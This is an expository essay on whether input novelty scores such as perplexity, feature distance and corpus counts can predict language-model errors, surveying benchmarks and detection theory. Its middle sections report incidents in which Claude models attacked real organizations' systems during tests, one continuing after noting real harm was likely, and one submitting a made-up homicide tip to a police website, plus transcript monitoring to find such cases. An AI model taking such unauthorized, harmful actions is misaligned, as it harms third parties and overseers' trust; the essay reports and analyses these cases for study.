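*How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) altered the chain of biological effects through which a drug acts on a disease, by adding, deleting or reversing a link. A change near the start of the chain involves the drug named in the question. A deeper change involves substances that the question doesn't directly connect to the drug or the disease, so the model has to work out the connection. All four models did worse on the deeper changes. When the test didn't require recalling the mechanism, the gap was smallest for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Both kinds of question use the same medical vocabulary, so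 the wording hardly reveals how far the change is from the named drug, even though that distance affected performance.

*CTE-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to software by altering the behavior of a simulated service and asking a model to predict the results, including cases where the alteration has no effect until later. In a small side experiment, DeepSeek V4-Flash correctly predicted 20 of the 37 steps that the alteration affected (54.1%) with reasoning off and 29 (78.4%) with reasoning on, using about 2,600 more tokens per prediction. The paper calls this experiment preliminary, but the result fits the idea that a model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to notice that the usual answer no longer applies.

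*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, the strongest in this group of studies, on open questions about the consequences of a changed premise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine what follows, than on others. The paper reports a figure of 35.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on "premise drift", an error in which an answer strays from the premise it started from. However, open questions about an altered world would be hard for anyone, and two people might well disagree about the answers. The scores therefore don't measure how much the unfamiliar rule lowers performance, whereas the difference between base 10 and base 9 scores does.

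The task can also change when a familiar-looking question no longer has an answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered 100 grade-school mathematics problems in seven ways to make 4,473 tests. Some alterations kept the answer the same but introduced paraphrases, misspellings or odd formatting. Others made the problem unanswerable, so the right response was to say so. These problems might leave out a necessary number, cite fabricated evidence, or assume something impossible, such as (in an invented example) a boy with five apples giving away eight.

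Golsefid ran the tests on four models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from o4-mini to a small open model. The stronger ones coped well with the surface changes. All four reliably declined to answer when information was missing or the evidence was fabricated, but they did badly on the impossible premises, where they tended to calculate a number anyway. An input novelty score would probably rank these cases in the wrong order, because a page of misspellings looks much less like ordinary text than a neat word problem about apples does. However, all four models also broke down when Golsefid appended conflicting instructions to a problem, which also made the prompt look unusual.

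### Tasks that the developer did not foresee

Textbooks cover number bases, and the people who train language models know about them. In the 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a stricter standard for novelty. The essay distinguishes success in situations that are new to the system from what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. A chess program meets new positions in almost every game, but its programmers knew chess, so its success may owe more to their understanding than to any ability to adapt. Chollet argued that developers can reach nearly any level of skill at a known task with enough data or built-in knowledge, so a high score on that task is little evidence of how well a system would learn a new one.

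The standard is practical for web-scale models because a tester can apply it without knowing the training distribution. The tester only has to invent tasks and keep them secret. Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with small colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with the color of the dot inside it. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are not public.

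Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. The version of o3 that OpenAI released soon afterwards solved about 3% of them, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. People could finish these games, but frontier models scored below 1% at launch. Several generations of models have come out since, so that figure doesn't show what the best models of December 2026 can do.

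People disagree about what the high scores mean. Some hold that a model that solves a secret puzzle has adapted to novelty, because it has worked out a rule nobody taught it. Chollet, who had long been skeptical of language models, considered the o3 result a real advance in this respect. Critics pointed out that OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but training on them does show a solver what sort of rule to expect. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, later found further support for the critics. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own code for turning numbers into colors, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the benchmark. The model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

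This dispute resembles the one about CLIP and sketches. Keeping ARC's test puzzles secret guarantees that each exact puzzle is new, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues guaranteed that the training data contained no near-copies of the test sketches. But the training data can still include similar puzzles, and in the CLIP experiments, removing the whole family of similar images accounted for most of the effect. A developer who wants a good ARC score can generate millions of grid puzzles, and grid puzzles are then no longer something the developer failed to foresee. So, strictly speaking, a public benchmark measures developer-aware generalization best when it is new.

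Scores may have collapsed from one version to the next because part of the skill was specific to the older puzzles, or because the newer version is harder, as its designers intended. We can't separate these explanations using the published scores. A fairer test would use tasks from a different family that people find equally hard. The critics' point also has limits, because knowing the color code doesn't solve a puzzle, and a model trained on millions of grids still has to pick the right rule from a few examples. So the high scores are probably evidence of adaptation within a familiar family of tasks.

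### Two situations behind one input

In the tests so far, something in the prompt stated or implied the new rule. An assistant that manages files for a small company might get no such cue. Every month someone asks it to delete last month's backups, and it does so because newer backups exist. One month the newer backups are corrupt, so deleting the old ones would destroy the only good copies. But the request is worded as usual, and the files in the folder have the usual kinds of names and sizes.

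The general argument is short. Let s be a situation, o(s) the input that a system receives in it, and a*(s) the right action. Suppose that there are two situations with

$$o(s_1) = o(s_2) = x \quad \text{and} \quad a^*(s_1) \neq a^*(s_2)$$

A system that chooses its action from the input alone will treat the two situations alike, and will be wrong in at least one of them. An input novelty score g can't separate them either, because g(o(s₁)) and g(o(s₂)) both equal g(x), so any threshold flags both situations or neither. A larger model or a better score doesn't change this.

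We can also say how much this costs. If a fraction p of the cases with input x are of the second kind, a system that always takes the usual action errs in a fraction p of them, and one that always takes the other action errs in a fraction 1 − p. Choosing at random gives something in between, so the error rate can't fall below

$$\min(p,\; 1-p)$$

If the newer backups are corrupt in one month out of 1,000, an assistant that always deletes the older backup will be wrong 0.1% of the time. An assistant that always asks a person first will never destroy the only good copy, but it will interrupt someone needlessly 999 times for each loss it prevents. A detector meant to pick out the bad month gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these cases, because it gives every month the same score.

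Deference can still be useful. The company can require a person to confirm every deletion of backups, and that rule would work. But the reason for the rule is that deletions can't be undone, so it would apply even to the most familiar request.

### Where the argument can fail

The logic is sound, so any objection has to be to a premise or to its relevance.

The premise that the inputs are identical is rarely exactly true. An agent's input can include dates, error messages, earlier conversation and the results of its own actions, so over a long task two different situations will usually produce different inputs. The agent's mistakes also affect its later inputs, and can lead it further into unfamiliar situations. The strict argument doesn't apply if the inputs differ at all. A weaker version still does, because a difference helps only if the system responds to it with the right action.

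Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real incidents that show both versions. During tests, Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them on the open internet. Their initial instructions could have been identical in a properly sealed test, where attacking the target was the assignment. Later the models were dealing with real systems, which can look different from simulated ones.

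Anthropic looked for further cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The signs were therefore present in the text, but there were more than two million flagged transcripts for every serious incident. Anyone who stopped because of such signs alone would almost always have done so in a harmless case.

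Better signs might not have been enough either. Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger hints that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that real harm had become more likely, but it continued attacking. The similarity between the two situations can't have been the only problem in that case, since the model detected a difference and still acted as before. Even a perfect signal of novelty would have helped only if something else in the system acted on it.

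Whether the two situations call for different actions depends on what "right" means. If we judge an action by its result, deleting the last good backup was wrong. If we judge it by the information available to the system, the right action depends only on the input, so two situations with the same input always call for the same action. By that standard the assistant was unlucky but made no mistake. Both are reasonable standards of competence. Someone comparing two assistants would want the second, because neither assistant could have done better with the information it had. The first matters to the company that lost its data and to anyone who hopes a detector will prevent harm.

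The remaining premise is that the decision depends only on the input the system already has. This need not hold for an agent, which can gather more input. The assistant could try to open one of the newer backups before deleting the old ones, and the result would distinguish the good month from the bad month. Indistinguishable inputs are therefore a much smaller problem for an agent with tools than for a classifier that must answer from a single picture.

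But the assistant can't use the novelty score to decide when to check. Before the check the two months look the same, so the assistant must either check every month or miss the bad one. It needs some other reason to check, such as a policy about deletions or an estimate of what could go wrong. Checking also takes time, and some facts can't be checked in advance. An agent may be unable to find out who reads its messages without sending one and seeing what happens. And however much an agent has learned, the same argument applies to any two situations it still can't distinguish.

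### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 a Claude model sent a made-up tip about a murder to a real police website. The incident illustrates how a familiar input can hide an unusual situation, though a single case can't show how often this happens. It is also an imperfect example, because some of what mattered was in plain view.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended model behavior. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the false tip. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal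 data, but they did not rule out ordinary forms.

One of the random pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the website gave no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic noticed it only on September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

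In some ways, very little in the input marked the case as unusual. Pages with a text box, optional contact fields and a submit button are among the most common on the web, and filling in a form is an obvious example task for such a page. Words like "homicide" and "police" are also common, since newspapers use them every day. A score for unfamiliar text probably would not have risen much, although only computing one for the page could settle that.

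A reader who understood the page would still have found a clear warning, because the page concerned a real death and the form went to people who investigate such deaths. The input therefore differed from a harmless one, such as a bakery's contact form, so the strict argument from indistinguishable inputs doesn't apply. The model had the relevant facts but didn't weigh them correctly. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that the model seems to have been "producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, it treated the form as an exercise, as it could have treated nearly every other form it was likely to meet in that job.

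The strict argument applies instead to whether the page was live. A saved copy on an isolated machine could have given the model exactly the same text, and a made-up tip submitted there would have reached nobody. No score computed from the page's text could distinguish the copy from the original. The model could still have avoided the harm without knowing whether the page was live, by choosing another example task or stopping before the last click. Either would have required it to consider what would happen if the page were live. Anthropic has since moved some of its tests on public websites offline, so a later model may see pages that read just like the originals but whose forms send nothing to anyone.

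## What an input novelty score measures

To find out whether the police page would have been unfamiliar to the model, we would need an input novelty score. This is a number, available before anyone checks the answer, that should rise as an input becomes less like some reference distribution. The common choices for language models are perplexity, distance in the model's internal features, and counts or nearest neighbors in a searchable corpus. Each needs a different kind of access and has a built-in reference distribution that users often leave unstated.

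### Perplexity

For a text of N tokens, let q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) be the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Then

$$PPL(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of k means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, the product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4.

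Computing perplexity takes one pass through the model and requires the model's probabilities for the input tokens. Anyone with the weights can get these probabilities, but users of a closed model often can't. They can score the text with an open model instead, but that changes the reference distribution, because perplexity depends on what the scoring model has learned. For this reason, *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns that scores from models with different training data are not directly comparable.

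Most researchers who use perplexity want to learn about the training corpus. Some use it to guess whether a particular text was in that corpus, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) includes this method among its baselines. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well perplexity reflects the corpus, using an OLMo model and its pretraining corpus, Dolma. They altered a set of simple true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, inverting the word order ("Yoda speak"), or translating them into French and Spanish. Across the versions, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the statements' short token sequences occur in Dolma. This correlation is strong, but it is between dataset averages and could be weaker for single statements.

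Perplexity also measures how predictable a text is, which isn't quite the same as how closely it resembles existing text. A line of nonsense repeated fifty times has low perplexity because a model can predict the rest after a few repetitions, although nobody may ever have written such a page. Some important changes hardly affect perplexity. When Haller and colleagues negated their statements, which turns true ones false and false ones true, average perplexity stayed the same.

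A variant uses the perplexity of the model's answer instead of the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested this on a summarization model trained on XSum, a collection of news articles. Perplexity scores for XSum overlapped heavily with those for other kinds of document, and the model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of XSum articles.

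### Distance in a model's features

Let z be the vector of a network's internal features for an input. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from a set of reference inputs, taking into account how much those inputs vary in each direction. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, use a version that needs no class labels. With μ as the average of the reference features and Σ as their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and how they vary together, the score is

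$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Suppose there are two features, unrelated to each other, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the average in the first feature scores (10/10)² = 1, which is unremarkable, while an input 10 units from the average in the second scores (10/1)² = 100.

The older version for classifiers computes a separate average μ_c for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one:

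$$S_{class}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

This avoids a problem with measuring distance from the overall average of the data. If cats form one cluster of features and dogs another, that average lies in the empty space between the clusters, and an airplane whose features fell there would get the lowest novelty score. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that text generation has this problem because the data form several clusters and there are no classes to separate them by.

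The score is computed from the model's internal activations, so only the developer or someone with the weights can compute it. Its reference distribution is whatever set of inputs the engineer used to calculate μ and Σ. For a web-scale model, this is almost never the pretraining corpus. An airline might use 10,000 past messages to its chatbot. A request for a sonnet would then get a high score, although the pretraining data contain many sonnets and the model can write one. The score would help the airline notice when someone is using the chatbot for something other than flights.

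### Counts and neighbors in a corpus

With a searchable corpus, we can measure familiarity without relying on the model at all. Haller and colleagues split each text into its m overlapping sequences of six tokens, g₁ to g_m, and looked up the number of times c(gᵢ) that each occurs in the corpus:

$$\text{familiarity}(x) = \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(g_i)\right)$$

A low score means the text is unfamiliar. The correlation above uses this score as its corpus measure. Because the formula averages the counts before taking the logarithm, one stock phrase can dominate the score. A text with four sequences that occur 0, 0, 0 and 1,000,000 times gets the same score as one whose four sequences each occur 250,000 times, even though three quarters of the first text's sequences are new.

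Counting a phrase is fast even in a very large corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports an index of 5 trillion tokens from four open corpora, and takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase in one of them, RedPajama. Getting the right corpus is harder. For a closed model, an outsider has to use a public corpus and hope that it resembles the model's training data. The measure of likeness is also very literal, because it matches exact sequences of tokens. *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that a capital letter or a leading space changes how a phrase splits into tokens, and so changes its count.

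Nearest-neighbor scores are less literal. They measure the distance from the input's embedding to the closest embedding in the corpus. Long and colleagues used this distance to measure how far the content of a picture had shifted. Computing it requires the documents and an embedding of each one.

### What a classifier's scores leave out

Even a computable score with a clear reference distribution may not show that an input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that most detectors built on classifiers can't show this even in principle. Feature distance measures whether the network's representation of an input is unusual, and label uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

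Feature distance fails when the network gives foreign and ordinary inputs similar features, as it did with the dogs in Li and colleagues' cat, airplane and truck example. It can also fail when useful features are present but irrelevant ones outweigh them. To measure this second effect, they used the OOD data to find the directions in feature space that best separated it from ImageNet, and kept only those. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of inputs will turn up.

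The usual measure of label uncertainty is the highest class probability, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. If an ordinary photograph of a desk shows a keyboard and a mouse, and both are classes, the classifier should split its probability between them, even though nothing about the photograph is unusual. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet pictures that have several valid labels with pictures from classes outside ImageNet's usual list, and uncertainty scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on ordinary pictures.

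Li and colleagues found the same with text. They tested BART, a 2019 language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on data like its training data. They set the detector's threshold so that 95% of such data passed as ordinary. About 95% of the items in SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, also passed, so the detector did no better than chance at telling the two apart. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so there is no reason for a model that handles it well to be uncertain. The result is evidence against uncertainty as a sign of a new distribution, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty is a good sign of error.

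### More data and larger models

Some researchers hoped to do better by separating two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, as in a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to know which model is right. If Θ stands for the possible settings of a model's parameters, weighted by how plausible they are given the training data, and H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, then

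$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term measures how much the plausible models disagree. Suppose there are two. If both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, their average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each model alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. A picture of an airplane might well produce this kind of disagreement, which makes the term attractive as a novelty score.

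Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grow. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, only one setting of the parameters would remain plausible. There would be no disagreement between plausible settings, so a detector based on that disagreement would never flag anything, even a photograph of an airplane. In a small experiment with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training data.

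This argument is strongest for models whose parameters the data can determine, like the single linear layer in that experiment. In a large network, many parameter settings might give the same predictions on every possible photograph of a pet but different predictions on airplanes. Some of that disagreement would then remain however much pet data the network was trained on, but training doesn't guarantee that it will remain on the inputs where an engineer needs it.

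Li and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly with DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data. They trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from OOD pictures using the model's features, and gave it labeled examples of both, which no real detector gets. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the AUROC stayed below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a bit too strong, since a more flexible classifier might have found a difference in the features that a linear one missed. Barkley and colleagues found that larger pretrained models do improve results on detection benchmarks for both pictures and text, but someone still has to choose which two datasets the detector should separate.

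### Why low density doesn't mean foreign

Generative models seem to avoid the problem with classifiers because they estimate p(x) directly. For continuous data such as idealized pictures, p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of space. The quantity we want is the probability that x came from elsewhere. If a share α of all inputs are foreign and follow a distribution p_out, Bayes' rule, as Zhang and Wischik apply it, gives

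$$P(\text{foreign} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{out}(x)}{\alpha\, p_{out}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{in}(x)}$$

A density model supplies only p_in. The answer also depends on α and on p_out.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary data are centered on 0 and the foreign data on 2. The points 2 and −2 are equally far from 0, so the density of the ordinary data is the same at both, about 0.054, and a density score can't distinguish them. But the density of the foreign data is highest at 2 and close to zero at −2. If half of all inputs are foreign, a point at 2 has an 88% chance of being foreign, and a point at −2 has about a 0.25% chance. If only 1% of inputs are foreign, the chance at 2 falls to about 7%, though neither density has changed.

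In this example, a worse model of the ordinary data makes a better detector. With the correct center of 0, low density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If we move the model's center far to the left, density falls steadily from left to right across the data, so the score ranks points by how far right they are. This is the best possible ranking here, with an AUROC of about 0.92, even though the model now fits the training data very badly. This works only because the foreign data lie to the right. If they were centered on −2 instead, the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.08, far below chance.

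A high-density input can also be rare. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) discuss 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that we would expect to see one of them and never all heads. A detector that flags improbable sequences would accept all heads because its probability is so high. Some researchers propose also flagging sequences with unusually high probability. Zhang and colleagues consider that choice arbitrary, since replacing one mixed sequence in the accepted set with all heads would give a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

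Real generative models show a similar problem. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test pictures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models and show that such errors can be small. Suppose that a million ordinary pictures are equally probable, and that a model mistakenly moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 foreign pictures. Each foreign picture then has a probability of one in a million and each ordinary one has 0.99 in a million, so the foreign pictures all rank higher. Yet the model still produces an ordinary picture 99% of the time, and its average score on ordinary data, which is what training optimizes, barely changes.

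### The same data in a different encoding

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density can mislead even when the model has no errors. Density depends on the units in which we write the data. If a reversible function f re-encodes a single number x as f(x), the new density is

$$p_{new}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{old}(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

so density falls where f stretches the scale and rises where f compresses it.

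A novelty score based on probability density depends on how the inputs are encoded. Suppose a light sensor gives readings from 0 to 1, with 80% spread evenly over the lower half and 20% over the upper half. The densities are 1.6 and 0.4, so bright readings look unusual. If a new sensor stretches the lower half of the scale by a factor of 1.6 and shrinks the upper half to 0.4 of its length, every reading has a density of 1 and none looks unusual. If it instead stretches the lower half by a factor of 8 and leaves the upper half alone, the densities become 0.2 and 0.4, and dark readings look unusual. The light and the chance of a bright reading are the same in all three cases. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable re-encoding can produce any ranking of the points by density.

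The formula doesn't apply directly to text, because each text has a probability rather than a density. But Le Lan and Dinh note that choices such as tokenization have a similar effect. Perplexity, for example, depends on the number of tokens. The short text with a total probability of 1/256 had a perplexity of 4 when split into four tokens. If another tokenizer splits it into eight tokens and the model gives the whole text the same probability, the perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2.

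Zhang and colleagues reply that re-encoding can't raise the density of an input that is impossible under the ordinary distribution, since a density of zero stays zero. In their view, a house number is not a possible CIFAR-10 picture. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight random noise in the pixels makes every picture possible, even if extremely improbable. Their position fits a web-scale language model better, because the web contains typos, pasted fragments and random strings.

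Le Lan and Dinh's preferred remedy is the ratio of two densities, p_in(x)/p_out(x). Re-encoding the inputs multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Zhang and Wischik add that no score can reach a higher AUROC than this ratio. Both advantages depend on knowing p_out, so someone has to specify how out-of-distribution inputs are distributed.

### No detector for every alternative

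Zhang and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable. For any score computed from a single input, even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the ordinary distribution, there is some other distribution that it can distinguish from the ordinary one no better than by guessing. The proof assumes a mild condition, roughly that many different inputs share the same score.

The proof changes the distribution of inputs without changing the distribution of scores. Suppose that a thousand ordinary emails all get a score of 3.7. In a new distribution, one of those emails appears as often as all thousand did together, the other 999 never appear, and everything else stays the same. Every score is exactly as common as before, so the AUROC is 0.5. A better score would separate these two distributions, but the same construction would then produce another distribution that the better score can't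 separate from the original.

The new distribution contains only ordinary emails, and nobody would want a system to stop and ask for help with one of them. The theorem confirms that "from any different distribution" is too broad a target, as the collection of tabby cats suggested, but it doesn't show that detectors must miss airplanes.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) work out which restrictions on foreign inputs make detection possible. Requiring only that ordinary and foreign inputs never coincide is not enough, because infinitely many boundaries between the two are consistent with the ordinary examples a detector has seen, however many there are. But if every foreign input is more than some known distance τ from every possible ordinary one, a detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and flag the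 rest. This method never accepts a foreign input, and with enough training examples it accepts nearly all ordinary ones. If the ordinary inputs also fit in a region of limited size, we can bound the number of examples needed in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because real datasets have helpful properties of this kind.

The method, a nearest-neighbor detector, assumes an empty gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A good embedding may well have such a gap between pet photographs and airplanes. A gap around the contents of the web is much less plausible, because the web contains text similar to almost anything a user might type. An engineer can restore the gap by choosing a narrower reference distribution, such as the airline's past messages, but the detector then finds requests that are unusual for the airline rather than for the pretraining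 data.

Another way to restrict the alternatives is to give a detector examples of foreign inputs, but it then recognizes only foreign inputs that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as a third class for everything else. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

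### Novelty and competence

Novelty is only a proxy for incompetence, so even a perfect novelty detector would sometimes be wrong about which inputs a model can handle. The table gives an example of each combination of novelty and competence, where novelty means how much an input's wording differs from ordinary web text. The entries are judgments about a model like o4-mini, one of several Golsefid tested.

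| | The model handles it | The model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar wording** | "What is 27 + 62?" | "Tom has five apples and gives away eight. How many are left?" |
| **Novel wording** | The all-capitals telegram asking for a Python function | A string of fault codes from a machine whose manual was never public |

A novelty flag marks the inputs in the bottom row. A system that refers flagged inputs to a person would refer the telegram unnecessarily and would answer the question about the apples itself, probably with a number.

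An input can also change columns while staying in the same row. If a developer trains the next model to notice impossible premises, it will handle the apple question, even though the question's wording is as familiar as before. If a user pastes the machine's manual into the conversation, the model can probably explain the fault codes, even though they are no more common on the web than before. An engineer who set a novelty threshold for the old model would have to test again whether flagged inputs still lead to errors.

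### 10,000 requests and 500 errors

Whether a flag is useful also depends on how many errors fall in each row. Suppose a model answers 10,000 requests and gets 500 wrong. A novelty score flags 200 of the requests, and the model got 40 of those (20%) wrong.

| | Requests | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as novel | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 460 | 4.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

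Flagged requests are about four times as likely to produce errors as the rest. A researcher could truthfully report that novelty predicts errors, and with this many requests the result would be statistically significant. But the flag catches only 40 of the 500 errors, or 8%. If the system sent all 200 flagged requests to people who never made a mistake, the overall error rate would fall from 5% to 4.6%. The flag's AUROC for detecting errors is about 0.53, counting ties as half.

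The share of errors that a flag catches is

$$\frac{\text{errors caught}}{\text{all errors}} = P(\text{flag}) \times \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{error})}$$

which here is 2% × (20% / 5%) = 8%. The ratio makes the flag look impressive, but it multiplies a very small number. Even if every flagged request were an error, the flag would catch 200 of the 500. To catch more, the engineer has to lower the threshold and flag more requests, and the extra ones will usually be less novel and, if novelty matters at all, less risky.

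Catching 8% of the errors could still justify 200 reviews if those were the worst errors, for example if one of the 40 would have destroyed a database. But the novelty score doesn't measure how much harm an error would do, so the engineer would need other evidence that novel requests are the dangerous ones. If a newer model had an error rate of 5% on both novel and familiar requests, the same 200 flags would catch 10 errors, as many as we would expect from picking 200 requests at random.

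## Whether input novelty predicts errors

The fourfold ratio in the last example was made up, but researchers have measured real ratios, and some of the effects are very large. Most of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, when models were much weaker and researchers could search the training corpora of several of them. The studies measure rarity in different ways, and some of their measures cannot be computed from the input alone.

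### Numbers and facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often each number occurs in the model's training corpus. The multiplication problems paired a number below 100 with one from 1 to 50, and the prompt included two solved examples. The model got 36% of these problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. For addition, which the model could mostly do, the gap was 16.8 points. For converting decades into years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, the gap was very small once the prompt contained eight examples.

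Even the rare numbers in this study occur millions of times in the corpus, so no sensible threshold would flag "23 times 18" as out-of-distribution. Frequent numbers are also often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 67, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of pretraining documents relevant to each question. For the question of where Dante was born, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

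People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the corpus) and training a model of 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had lost only a few.

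This is the best evidence that rarity in the training data causes errors, but the count covers documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. A system can't use it to decide whether to defer on a question about Dante, because that decision comes before the system has the answer, "Florence". Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting only the documents that mention the subject. That count correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer occurred together fewer than five times, which are the ones where a warning would help most. The subject count can be high even when the question is about something obscure, such as a little-known episode in Dante's life.

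Sometimes a rare name in the question is enough to predict an error. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures. It was right for 99% of the group mentioned most online and 23% of the group mentioned least, although Wikipedia gives all of their birthdays. If few pages mention a person, even fewer give their birthday, so a rare name in the question is good evidence that the answer is rare too. Other studies have also found that models remember obscure facts badly, according to *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset for testing whether obscure subjects also impair commonsense reasoning.

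An outsider can estimate such counts even for a closed model. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public text collections, one of them Wikipedia, and found that their document counts for the same trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The estimates could be less accurate if the model's developers added a lot of synthetic text.

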